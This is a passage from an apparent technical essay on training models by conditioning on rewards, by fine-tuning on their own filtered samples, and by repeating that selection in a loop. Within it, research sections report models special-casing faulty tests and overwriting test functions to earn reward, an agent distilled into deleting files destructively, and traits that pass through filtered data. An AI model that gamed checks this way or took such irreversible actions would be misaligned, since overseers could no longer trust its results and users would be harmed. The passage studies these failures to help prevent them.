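π(a|s,g) = β(a|s) · P(g|s,a) / P(g|s).

The fraction is the density ratio. Suppose the demonstrators took a shortcut 10 percent of the time and earned 50 points in 40 percent of those cases, but in only 4 percent of the others, so that 7.6 percent of all cases earned 50 points. Requesting 50 points then raises the shortcut's frequency from 10 to 53 percent, the same as if the developer had cloned only the 50-point episodes. The request can't make any action in this situation more than 1/0.076, or about 13, times as likely.

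This equivalence assumes unlimited data. With little data, the conditioned model has the advantage of being able to learn how the task works from poor episodes. In the small Atari datasets on which strict filtering did so badly, Decision Transformer scored 268 on Breakout and 106 on Pong, well above both filtered and plain cloning. On Qbert, it did no better than plain cloning. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) also point out the drawback that the model has to represent a policy for every possible return, which may take a larger network.

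### Outcomes that depended on chance

The formula credits an action for a high return even if chance produced it, so asking for a high return favors lucky gambles, just as filtering by return does.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) proved which requests avoid this problem. A perfectly trained model reliably delivers a requested outcome only if learning that an episode had that outcome reveals nothing more about how the environment responded to the actions. The average winnings of a gambler's strategy meet this condition, but the total winnings from an episode do not, because a high total shows that the dice fell well.

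Their method, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with such an average. One network sorts episodes into clusters that reveal what the agent did. A second network tries to predict the environment's responses from the clusters, and the first learns to form clusters that don't help it. ESPER then labels every episode with the average return of its cluster and trains a return-conditioned model as usual. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, this raised performance from 0.57 to 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048 and from 0.80 to 0.99 on Connect Four against an opponent that played partly at random. Paster and colleagues add that the problem doesn't show up on the usual benchmarks because they involve almost no randomness.

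Chance also undermines the limit on density ratios. Suppose half of all episodes begin with a windfall of 10 points, and the only other way to earn 10 is a harmful trick that demonstrators use one time in a thousand. Half the recorded episodes end with 10 points, nearly all because of the windfall, so a filter that keeps only these episodes can at most double the frequency of anything in the data. But when the model runs and gets no windfall, its target is still 10, and only the trick earned 10 in that situation. The model therefore uses the trick in every episode without a windfall, which is half of all episodes. A model trained to imitate only the 10-point episodes would do the same.

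The density-ratio limit describes the selected data. A policy that copies the actions in those data cannot reproduce the lucky outcomes that followed them, so its own results may differ from the data. The results match the data when the environment is deterministic, as it is when a language model writes an answer, because each word it picks is added to the text.

### When the method is guaranteed to work

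Brandfonbrener and colleagues state three conditions for a task of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step:

1. From every starting situation, at least a share α of the recorded episodes earn the requested return.
2. At every step, the reward or the next situation departs from a fixed rule with probability at most ε.
3. The program lowers the target by exactly the reward received.

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the average return then falls short of the request by at most

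ε · (1/α + 2) · H².

Suppose H is 10 and one step in a thousand goes differently than expected. If a tenth of the episodes earned the requested return, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of 10. If only one in a hundred did, the bound is 10.2 points, which exceeds the maximum of 10 and so guarantees nothing. In a deterministic task the bound is zero, so requesting the best achievable return yields the best policy, provided that some episodes in the data earned that return.

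Meeting that last requirement can take a very large number of episodes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic task with two routes. On the better route, each rewarded action earns one point, but demonstrators choose the rewarded action only a tenth of the time. On the worse route, each rewarded action earns half a point, and they choose it half the time. Earning three points takes three rewarded actions on the better route, with a probability of 1/1,000, or six on the worse route, with a probability of 1/64. Asking for three points therefore favors the worse route by about 16 to 1. Only a total above H/2, where H is the episode length, identifies the better route, and for H = 20 fewer than one episode in 10 billion earns that much. A critic doesn't need such rare episodes because it can combine parts of different ones.

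They also tested this on a simulated point moving in a plane, with a reward of 1 in a goal region and −1 in a ring around it. Random walks that reached the goal usually lost more in the ring than they gained at the goal, so almost no recorded episode had a positive return, and the return-conditioned models never learned to achieve one. The models performed well when the reward instead increased gradually toward the goal.

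These results compare return conditioning with an optimal policy. A much broader guarantee holds if the aim is only to improve on the demonstrators. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that when labels record success or failure, an exact request for success never lowers the success rate, even when outcomes are random. The relative improvement depends on how much success rates differ between the actions that demonstrators take. Suppose one action succeeds 99 percent of the time and another 1 percent, and demonstrators choose the better one 1 percent of the time. They succeed about 2 percent of the time, and a request for success raises this to 50 percent. If instead the actions succeed 50.5 and 49.5 percent of the time and demonstrators choose them equally often, the rate rises from 50 to 50.005 percent. When success conditioning fails to help, it therefore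 barely changes the policy, and a developer can detect this by comparing the two policies without running new trials.

The guarantee applies only to success as the label defines it, so it doesn't protect against a flawed scorer. Russo shows that even a threshold on the true reward can cause harm if set too high, because it then favors volatile options over a reliably good one, as the strictest filter did in the gambling example.

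### Requests beyond the data

If no recorded episode earned the requested return, P(g|s) is zero and the formula is undefined. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the training objective does not constrain the policy's behavior in this case. The network will still produce some action by extrapolating. Extremal Goodhart applies here, because the data support the link between label and behavior only within their own range. The limit on density ratios also no longer holds. Best-of-n sampling cannot fail in this way at any n, since it can only return something the imitator wrote.

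A model's return can differ from the one requested even when the request is within the range of the training data. Emmons and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of mediocre and expert walking. A request for 100 produced a return of about 70, and a request for 110 produced about 105. The model could copy the mediocre or the expert walking but nothing between them, so a small change in the request caused a large jump in the return.

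Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured the returns achieved when higher returns were requested. With RvS, the achieved return followed the request up to roughly the best return in the data, but often dropped sharply beyond that, especially when most of the recorded episodes were poor. The table compares scores that Emmons and colleagues obtained by tuning the request for each task with scores that Nguyen and colleagues obtained by always requesting expert performance. On this scale, a random policy scores 0 and expert performance is 100.

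| Task and data | Tuned request | Score at tuned request | Score at request of 100 | Score at 100 with CWBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, partly trained agent | 40 | 41.6 | 16.2 | 42.2 |
| HalfCheetah, agent throughout training | 40 | 38.0 | −0.4 | 40.4 |
| Walker, agent throughout training | 90 | 60.6 | 54.0 | 72.8 |
| Hopper, agent throughout training | 90 | 73.5 | 87.7 | 87.7 |

On the second dataset, asking for too high a score turned a moderately good policy into one no better than random. Tuning the requested score avoids this but requires trials on the real task, which offline learning is supposed to make unnecessary.

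Nguyen and colleagues' remedy, CWBC, gives high-return episodes more weight in training. It also takes the top 5 percent of episodes, raises their return labels above the best return in the data, and trains the model to produce the same actions under the inflated labels. The model thus learns to respond to an excessive request by acting roughly as in the best episodes. CWBC raised the average score of RvS across nine datasets from 64.6 to 76.5.

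Decision Transformer's performance fell much less than RvS's when the requested score was too high, apparently because the excessive targets didn't affect its actions. It receives the target and the situation as separate inputs, so its actions can depend on the situation alone when the target makes no sense. When Nguyen and colleagues merged the two into one input, its performance fell as RvS's had.

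*Decision Transformer* reports some successful extrapolation. On the Atari games Seaquest and Qbert, the researchers asked for 1,450 and 2,500 points, about five times the best return in the data, and the model averaged 1,129 and 2,216. But plain cloning, which receives no request, averaged 969 and 2,464, so the requests can't have contributed much. The cloning scores are also far above the implied maximums in the data, about 290 and 500, so the recorded and tested scores may not be on the same scale.

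Later work mostly tries to make models follow requests more closely. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) aims to minimize the absolute difference between the target and the achieved return. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) distinguishes the return in the data from the return a user requests, and *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) uses estimated action values to guide the request. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the Bayes formula to several objectives at once. Requests that combine objectives run out of matching examples sooner, because if a tenth of episodes earn a high reward and an independent tenth are very safe, only one in a hundred meets both criteria.

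### Observing a high score and producing one

A closer match between the requested score and the result is not always an improvement. The essay about the imitator whose books all argued that the sky is blue also considers a reader who knows from experience how often a book rated 4.8 stars is good. That experience also applies to an imitator's books if they match the real books that received this rating, but it may not apply to books that developers have optimized to receive it.

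Suppose a few books beg their readers for five stars and always succeed:

| Kind of book | Share of all books | Chance of 4.8 stars | Share if the imitator is asked for the label | Share after tuning until the rating is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20% | 10% | 83% | 0% |
| Mediocre | 80% | 0.5% | 17% | 0% |
| Begs for stars | 0.01% | 100% | 0.4% | 100% |

Only about 9 percent of the books written on request would be rated 4.8 stars, because a book's rating also depends on who happens to review it. A developer might see this as a failure and keep training the imitator until every book it writes gets that rating, but this would remove all the good books.

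The conflict disappears if the score depends only on the text, as when a program rates its sentiment. Every text with a given label in the data then gets the same label when scored again, so an accurate imitator can satisfy the request while preserving the natural mix. The essay's author gave only 45 percent credence to the broader claim that tuned imitators can match people's expectations in this way. The imitator must also be accurate for rare labels, where it has the fewest examples.

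### Quality labels for language models

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) applies return conditioning to the first stage of a language model's training. A scorer rates each sentence or line in the training documents, and a program puts a "good" marker before those that reach a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model learns from all of the text. To generate text, the researchers start with the "good" marker, and in their tests on toxicity and personal information they block the model from writing either marker.

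Suppose a tenth of all sentences are harmful, and the scorer marks 5 percent of the harmful ones and 95 percent of the others as good. Given the "good" marker, a perfectly trained model writes a harmful sentence 0.6 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. The harmful sentences that remain are the kind the scorer misses. Removing the sentences marked bad from the training data would have the same effect on ordinary output, but the labeled model has also learned to write harmful text, and anyone who can enter the "bad" marker can ask for it.

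*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis that includes this work, notes that raising the threshold leaves fewer sentences marked "good" when labeling and less training text when filtering. Labeling also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers suspect that text without markers had become unfamiliar to it, and that leaving some training sentences unmarked would help. When they introduced the markers only after ordinary pretraining, the model's behavior and general ability both got noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens.

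Russo's theory applies particularly well to text generation, which is deterministic in the relevant sense. If a model's training penalty on successful answers exceeds the ideal by Δ nats, its success rate is within √(Δ/2) of the rate that exact conditioning would achieve. An excess of 0.02 nats guarantees a success rate within 10 percentage points of that rate. But Δ is the total for a whole answer, so an excess of 0.02 nats per word in a 500-word answer adds up to 10 nats, which makes the bound useless.

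With only two markers, a user cannot request higher quality than the data contain, because no marker stands for "better than good". A numerical quality score makes such a request possible. If the training text has scores from 1 to 9, a user can still type 10, and the model has no examples of text with that score.

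## Fine-tuning a model on its own best samples

A developer can train the imitator on its own best answers so that it gives high-scoring answers by default, without being asked for a high score at run time. In one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the imitator generates several answers to each of many prompts, and a scorer rates them. The developer keeps the best answer to each prompt, or every answer that passes a test, and trains the imitator on the kept answers with the ordinary imitation penalty, as if people had written them.

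Best-of-64 sampling generates 64 answers for every question. Fine-tuning the model on the highest-scoring answers moves that computation into training, and afterwards the model needs to generate only one. But this weakens a safeguard, which is that best-of-n selection can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the original model. The selected training answers still stay within that limit, though it no longer strictly holds when the fine-tuned model generalizes to new prompts, where no scorer has checked its answers.

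Meta used the method in 2023 for the chat version of Llama 2, keeping the answers that a reward model scored highest. DeepSeek used it in 2025 for its reasoning model R1. The company drew several solutions per problem from a version already partly trained by reinforcement learning and kept only the correct ones, which yielded about 600,000 reasoning samples. It then trained the original base model on these and about 200,000 other examples. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes the same practice for agents that search the web and write reports. Developers fine-tune these agents on successful trajectories (complete records of an agent's actions) from stronger models or from the agent's own runs, often as a warm-up before reinforcement learning.

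### Why this is reinforcement learning

Suppose a verifier passes a share a of the imitator's answers to a prompt. Let u(y) be the density ratio of answer y, here its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the original one. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the trained model's expected reward J is simply its pass rate. That equals the average of u(y) over the original model's answers, with failures counted as zero. Any positive number satisfies u ≥ 1 + ln u, because the logarithm never rises above its tangent at u = 1. Applying this to each passing answer gives

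J ≥ a · (1 + average of ln u over the kept answers).

The average of ln u is the amount by which training has lowered the imitation penalty on the kept answers. If L₀ is that penalty before training and L the penalty afterwards, then

J ≥ a · (1 + L₀ − L).

Training a model only to imitate the kept answers also raises a lower bound on its expected reward. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, use this connection to explain why fine-tuning on filtered data often works well. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, drop the terms that don't depend on the trained model from the bound. The resulting bound can never exceed zero, so it is trivially true, but the same training maximizes it.

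Before training, L equals L₀ and the floor equals the actual pass rate. If a is 20 percent and the model copies the kept answers perfectly, each becomes five times as likely and the penalty falls by ln 5, or 1.6 nats. The floor rises to 52 percent, although the model now passes every time. If a is 1 percent, the same perfect copying raises the floor only to 5.6 percent. The bound is therefore loose once the model has moved far from where it started. It also applies to the verifier's reward, so a wrong answer that passes counts as a success.

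Fine-tuning a model on its own passing answers and basic reinforcement learning start by adjusting the model in the same direction. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) gives the gradient, or direction of adjustment, for each method. Basic reinforcement learning draws an answer from the current model and multiplies the gradient of its log probability by the reward. If passing answers earn 1 and failing answers earn 0, the failing answers contribute nothing, which leaves the imitation gradient on the passing ones. The methods diverge after the first update because reinforcement learning draws new answers from the changed model, while fine-tuning continues with the old batch.

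Matching reinforcement learning also requires keeping every passing answer. A prompt with a 90 percent pass rate then supplies 90 times as many training examples as one with a 1 percent pass rate. Keeping only one answer per prompt gives hard problems more weight than reinforcement learning would.

Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by weighting the kept samples, which makes training behave more like reinforcement learning. Their method reached 66.7 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Zhu and colleagues show how a related method can fail. It weights each demonstration by the probability the model already gives it, so likely demonstrations gain weight and become likelier still, and the model drifts away from its starting point. After this training on 10,000 medical questions, a Llama 2 model's average accuracy fell from 31.4 to 29.2 percent, whereas ordinary fine-tuning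 raised it to 33.4 percent. When a KL penalty was added to keep the model close to the original, the weighted method reached 42.0 percent. These experiments used existing demonstrations, but the same feedback loop can occur when the model writes its own.

### What the discarded failures could teach

Filtering discards failed answers, so the model isn't directly trained to avoid them. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, explain why developers accept this limitation. If training on a fixed batch rewards the model for lowering the log probability of failures, it never reaches an optimum. Cutting a failure's probability from one in a million to one in 100 million gets the same reward as cutting it from one in ten to one in 1,000, so training can keep pushing the probability down until it wrecks the model. Imitating only successes is stable because it has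 a definite optimum, the distribution of the kept answers.

Discarding failed samples wastes the most computation on hard problems. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time and writes 16 answers, it has only a 15 percent chance of solving it at least once, so most such problems contribute nothing to training. Le Roux and colleagues add that without training against failures, the model stays closer to the distribution it sampled from, which limits how far it can improve before it needs new samples. This limit is partly an advantage for a developer worried about overoptimization.

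Their own method keeps the failures but multiplies each one's weight by its current probability divided by its probability when sampled, capped at 1. As the model becomes less likely to produce a failure, that failure has less effect on training. On GSM8K, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters kept improving under this rule long after the point where naive use of failures had made it worse. *Agent Q* (2024), which trained web agents, likewise reports that fine-tuning on filtered trajectories tends to do worse than standard reinforcement learning, particularly on reasoning. It notes that the filtered objective does not explicitly penalize distance from the original model. Only the number of training rounds limits that distance.

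### Copying best-of-n sampling into the model

Training on the winners of best-of-n sampling minimizes the forward KL divergence, which is large if the model gives little probability to answers that best-of-n sampling often returns. A model trained this way tends to spread its probability too widely if it can't match the best-of-n distribution exactly. The backward KL divergence is large if the model writes answers that best-of-n sampling seldom returns, and minimizing it can make the model concentrate on a few safe answers.

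*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) combines the forward and backward KL divergences. Minimizing the forward divergence is ordinary fine-tuning on the best samples, and minimizing the backward divergence is reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling reweights answers in proportion to e^((n−1)·ln F), where F is the share of original samples that score lower. The optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β reweights them in proportion to e^(reward/β). The two are the same when the reward is ln F and β is 1/(n − 1), so n = 64 corresponds to a penalty strength of 1/63.

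With this reward, moving from the 1st percentile to the median gains 3.9, while moving from the median to the top gains only 0.7, so the method pushes harder against bad answers than toward exceptional ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this, together with using ranks instead of raw scores, makes the method more resistant to reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task. Ranks remove the influence of extremely large scores, but they don't help against an exploit that ranks first, because its percentile is as high as that of an excellent answer.

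In tests on news summaries with n between 4 and 16, a model trained on an equal mix of the two divergences came close to the best-of-n distribution by both measures. A model fine-tuned on the winners alone reached lower score percentiles. Plain imitation may therefore produce weaker selection than best-of-n sampling with the same n. The researchers also used a version of BOND to train Google's Gemma models, repeating the step many times with n = 2.

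BoNBoN, the method with which Gui and colleagues trained Pythia to imitate best-of-8 sampling, fine-tunes on the best sample for each prompt and adds a second penalty that compares the best with the worst. The size of the change is known in advance. In a perfect copy of best-of-n sampling, the log probability of the best answer rises relative to that of the worst by (n − 1) times the difference in their ln F. On average this comes to

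(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

or about 18 nats for n = 8. The second penalty pulls the difference toward this value. Because the target is finite, the model has no incentive to keep driving down the worst answer's probability, which is what made training on failures unstable.

### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

A verifier usually checks only the end of a sample, such as the final number in a solution or the state of a website after an agent has finished. Fine-tuning, however, trains the model to imitate every word and action in the sample. If an agent completed its task but opened a private file for no reason, the model learns that step along with the useful ones.

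Filtering multiplies a feature's share of the samples by the pass rate of samples with that feature, divided by the overall pass rate. Suppose a tenth of a model's solutions use an invalid shortcut that happens to give the right answer 60 percent of the time on the training problems, while the other solutions are right 20 percent of the time. The overall pass rate is 24 percent, so the shortcut's share rises from 10 percent to 25 percent of the kept solutions. These solutions all have correct answers, but a model fine-tuned on them uses the shortcut more often, including on problems where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. One round of filtering leaves a feature unrelated to passing as common as before, whether the feature is harmless or harmful.

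DeepSeek filtered the reasoning in its R1 samples by removing samples with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. These filters made the reasoning more readable but did not check whether it was sound.

### The perfect-labels experiment

In the shortcut example, the harmful feature spreads because it helps samples pass. ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested whether cheating could spread even when the filter removed every answer that cheated. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems together with test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass all the tests, a program had to treat that one input as a special case and return the wrong result. The researchers counted such programs as hacks. The experiment had three steps:

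1. The model solved the problems under a system prompt, a standing instruction, that told it to pass the tests even by special-casing, or it would receive no reward. It produced hacks 28 percent of the time.
2. The researchers drew ten answers per problem, selected ones that a language model judged not to be hacks, and removed any remaining hacks. Checking by hand, they found and removed two or three more that the judge had missed. This left 146 samples.
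3. They fine-tuned the model on these samples with the instruction to special-case deleted.

After training on clean samples with the instruction deleted, the model hacked significantly more often on new problems from the same collection than it had before training, although none of the samples contained a hack. When the researchers kept the instruction during training, the same samples made hacking less common.

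The probable cause is the reasoning that came before the code. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the test cases in half of the clean samples, stated an intention to pass them in 32 percent, and noted that one of them was wrong in 20 percent. In one sample, the task was to write a function that returns the largest of three numbers. The model reasoned that it should return the first number in some cases to satisfy the faulty test, then wrote a correct program. A filter that checks only the code would accept this sample.

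The density ratio helps explain how other effects of training could outweigh a filter that removed all the hacks. Discarding 28 percent of a pool makes the remaining samples at most 1.4 times as likely as they were under the special-casing instruction. But reasoning about how to satisfy tests may be common under that instruction and rare without it. Training with the instruction deleted can therefore make such reasoning many times more likely in ordinary use, and the filter places no limit on that increase.

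The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on the samples from GPT-4o-mini. Hacking increased in GPT-4o and decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before the training. Every model hacked more than it did when trained with the instruction left in. Since the effect also appeared in other models, a hidden signal that only GPT-4o-mini could detect can't be the whole explanation.

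One reader of the post suspected that the filter had removed the problems where hacking comes naturally, leaving a skewed set. This is less likely because the researchers drew ten answers per problem, and even a problem that invites hacking usually yields at least one clean answer. Another reader doubted that the judge had caught every hack, but the researchers had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. A third objection, which is correct, is that the post's comparison with ordinary training exaggerates the effect of the clean samples. The post reports that the clean samples produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone, but the ordinary training kept the special-casing instruction, so the model may have learned to hack only when told to.

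Training on the code without the reasoning would be a more informative test. Several readers proposed it, and ariana_azarbal agreed that it would be valuable. If hacking no longer increased, the reasoning would clearly be responsible. The researchers also caution that they studied only one coding task, and that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. Still, the result shows that training on the samples that pass the filter can do harm even when the labels on final answers are perfect.

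*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found a similar gap in reinforcement learning. The model could cheat by overwriting the function that tested its code. Screening with perfect labels removed every response in which this made a wrong solution pass, yet hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. The screen kept responses that overwrote the function unsuccessfully, as well as those that overwrote it but also solved the problem. In an example run, such attempts made up most of the responses that passed the screen. Because the screen only removed hacks and never penalized them, the model did not learn that hacking was bad.

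### Traits that pass through filtered data

In the perfect-labels experiment, a careful reader could have found suspicious passages in the training data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported cases where no such passage exists and called the effect subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated and extended the experiment. The researchers instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal or person, then had it continue sequences of random numbers. They kept only correctly formatted numbers. They then trained a student, which started as the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of these sequences and asked it for its favorite animal or person.

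In one of the largest effects, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78 percent of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher told to love him, compared with 0.06 percent after training on numbers from an uninstructed teacher. A simple classifier could barely distinguish a panda-loving teacher's sequences from control sequences. It ranked a random pair correctly 53 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50.

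The effect varied by model and by animal. It was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. Qwen named some animals, including elephants and dogs, less often after training on their numbers.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that subliminal learning is robust. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. They found that the effect grew and then shrank as they added more of these weights, and that it disappeared when they trained the whole network. It also depended on the system prompt. Qwen normally mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers about favorite animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4 percent of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only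 12.9 percent with no system prompt. For open models, this is good evidence that the effect is fragile. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning procedure is not public, so the dependence on LoRA may not hold there.

Agent trajectories can pass more of a teacher's behavior to a student than random numbers can. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts when milder actions were available. The teacher then wrote 400 trajectories for safe tasks such as listing directories, and a filter discarded any that contained words such as "remove" or "wipe" or named a destructive tool. A student trained on the rest chose a destructive action first in 35.5 percent of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2 percent for the original model.

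That average covers three training runs that ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 percent. Part of the increase came from training on a teacher's outputs in general, not from this teacher's bias. A control experiment showed that this general effect vanished once agents could investigate before acting. In that setting, 33.9 percent of the student's episodes still ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4 percent for the original model. The filter may also have created a pattern in the training data, since it kept between 64 and 245 of the biased teacher's 400 trajectories but nearly all of those from the control teachers. Dang and colleagues warn that inspecting examples one at a time can miss a pattern that the filter creates across the whole collection.

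Subliminal learning works mainly between models that share the same starting weights, which is always the case when a model trains on its own samples. A model that trains directly on its own outputs already has any trait they could transmit, but a trait can spread when an earlier version learns from samples written by a later or specially instructed version. DeepSeek did this for R1 by training the original base model on data written by a version trained with reinforcement learning. There is no evidence that R1 inherited a hidden trait, but checking the samples for correct answers would not have ruled it out.

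*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), which demonstrated subliminal learning on seven new tasks, looks for the transmitted traits in the trained weights instead of the text. It compares how different datasets change a student's weights. The changes related to skill vary between datasets because each task calls for different skills, but the change that carries the trait barely varies. The method is meant to find a trait that nobody specified or thought to test for.

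## Repeating selection and training in a loop

After fine-tuning an imitator on its best samples, a developer can sample from the new model, select again and train again. Each round starts with a model trained on answers selected in earlier rounds, so light selection in every round can add up to very strong selection overall.

### How selection compounds

Suppose training copies best-of-n sampling perfectly in each round and the scorer never changes. Let F(y) be the share of the original model's answers that score lower than y. The best of n draws scores lower than y only if all n draws do, so after one round the share of answers scoring lower than y is F(y)ⁿ. Each further round raises this to the power n again, so after k rounds the exponent is n^k. This is the same result as drawing n^k answers from the original model and keeping the best. Sessa and colleagues base an iterative version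 of BOND on this fact.

Five rounds of best-of-10 sampling are therefore equivalent to best-of-100,000, with a KL divergence of about 10.5 nats. Adding the KL divergences between successive models gives only 7.0 nats, or 1.4 per round. This sum is too low because the final answers come almost entirely from the top of every earlier round's distribution, where the density ratio between successive models was close to 10.

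The table applies this to the earlier example in which one answer in 10,000 is a top-scoring exploit worth −5, five standard deviations below the average ordinary answer.

| Rounds of best-of-10 | Equivalent n | KL divergence (nats) | Share of exploits | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.1% | 1.53 |
| 2 | 100 | 3.6 | 1% | 2.43 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 5.9 | 10% | 2.46 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 8.2 | 63% | −1.74 |
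| 5 | 100,000 | 10.5 | nearly 100% | −5.00 |

True value barely changes in the third round, which a developer could mistake for harmless saturation, and then collapses in the fourth.

Sessa and colleagues ran their iterative method on news summaries with n = 2 and n = 4. The reward kept rising after single-round versions with n = 4, 8 and 16 had leveled off. At a given reward, the iterative and single-round versions had about the same KL divergence. Sessa and colleagues see not having to choose a large n in advance as an advantage. But the number of rounds sets the effective n, and they tracked only the proxy score, so the experiment doesn't show when the loop should have stopped.

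### The limit with a fixed verifier

This compounding stops if the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer. If a share p of the model's answers pass and training copies them perfectly, each becomes 1/p times as likely, and all of the model's answers then pass. Further filtering discards nothing, so the total KL divergence never exceeds the first round's ln(1/p), which is 4.6 nats for a first pass rate of 1 percent. Wrong answers that pass also make up the same share of the output after every round.

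The limit disappears if the standard rises each round. A developer who keeps the top tenth of the current model's answers in each of five rounds ends up with the top 1 in 100,000 of the original model's answers, a KL divergence of 11.5 nats from that model. Inconsistent verdicts also remove the limit, which is why padding could come to dominate the output in the earlier example even though the preference for it was modest.

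In practice, training copies imperfectly, which usually slows the compounding. If each round of best-of-10 sampling has only the effect of best-of-5, five rounds are equivalent to best-of-3,125. A finite sample can also miss a rare exploit. With 500 prompts and ten draws for each, the first round has a 61 percent chance of containing no examples of it.

Generalization can speed up the compounding, because a model learns habits as well as individual answers. If selection picks answers that cite invented sources on a few prompts, the model may start inventing sources on many others, including some where it had done so extremely rarely. The n^k limit on density ratios then no longer holds for those prompts.

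Both effects also change the verifier result. A trained model still fails some problems, so later rounds still have wrong answers to filter out. It may also begin to solve problems it had almost no chance of solving before, and ln(1/p) was never a tight limit for those problems. The proportions among the passing answers can drift. If the developer keeps only a few solutions per problem, some valid methods drop out by chance, and later rounds may never recover them.

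### Expert iteration

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration and used it to learn the board game Hex. In each round, a slow search program called the expert finds good moves, and a neural network called the apprentice learns to imitate them. The apprentice then guides the next search toward promising moves, which makes the expert stronger.

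The expert was a search program that simulated 10,000 games for each move. With guidance from a trained network, it won 97 percent of games against the same search without one, whereas doubling the number of simulations won only 56 percent. In one round, the network can improve at most to the expert's level, and how close it gets depends on how well it imitates the expert. Play improved in every round, and later networks comfortably beat the search programs that earlier ones had been trained to imitate. The final program won 75 percent of games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both used 10,000 iterations per move. It was still improving when training ended.

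DeepMind independently developed the same method for AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games. Anthony and colleagues estimate that its training used about 100,000 times as much computation as their program's. AlphaGo Zero adopted a new expert only after that expert had beaten the old one.

Strong selection over many rounds is much safer in these games than in most tasks because the score is the game's result and the goal is to win. Both programs also used learned estimates of who was ahead, but the results of finished games kept correcting those estimates.

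### Training on checked answers

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar loop to reasoning in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. Each round uses rejection-sampling fine-tuning, keeping written reasoning that led to a correct answer. Later rounds sample from the most recently fine-tuned model but train the original model again. This restart reduces overfitting, but earlier selection still affects the result because the new training data come from the previous round's model.

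The loop stops improving the model when the model stops solving new problems. Zelikman and colleagues therefore give the model the correct answer to each problem it failed as a hint, ask it for reasoning that leads to that answer, and train it on that reasoning with the hint removed. In their addition experiment, the model at first solved fewer than 1 percent of two-digit problems. After 16 rounds, its accuracy on problems with up to five digits was 89.5 percent, compared with 76.3 percent for a model trained to answer directly.

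In preliminary tests for *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) found that the hints substantially increased the number of solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning. Even without hints, a guess on a five-way multiple-choice question passes the answer check a fifth of the time. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR-style training also often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

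An earlier method, reinforced self-training (ReST), trains several times on each batch of samples and raises the score threshold each time, so it avoids the fixed verifier's limit. Singh and colleagues simplified it into ReST-EM, which uses a pass-or-fail check and restarts training from the original model each round. They tested it on Google's PaLM 2 models, drawing 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data.

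On MATH, the larger model reached 41.0 percent after two rounds and 41.9 percent after three, a total gain of about 6 points. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3 percent, so repetition helped slightly more than extra sampling. On the programming set APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and test accuracy fell in the second. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising on both datasets. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS had only 2,342 training problems, compared with 7,500 for MATH. Checking each solution with the verifier could not reveal that what the model learned no longer carried over to new problems.

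ReST-EM raised the share of problems solved at least once at every number of attempts tested, in contrast to the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found after reinforcement learning. Continuing from the previous round's model, rather than restarting from the base model each round, gave similar results on APPS but substantially worse results on a different programming test.

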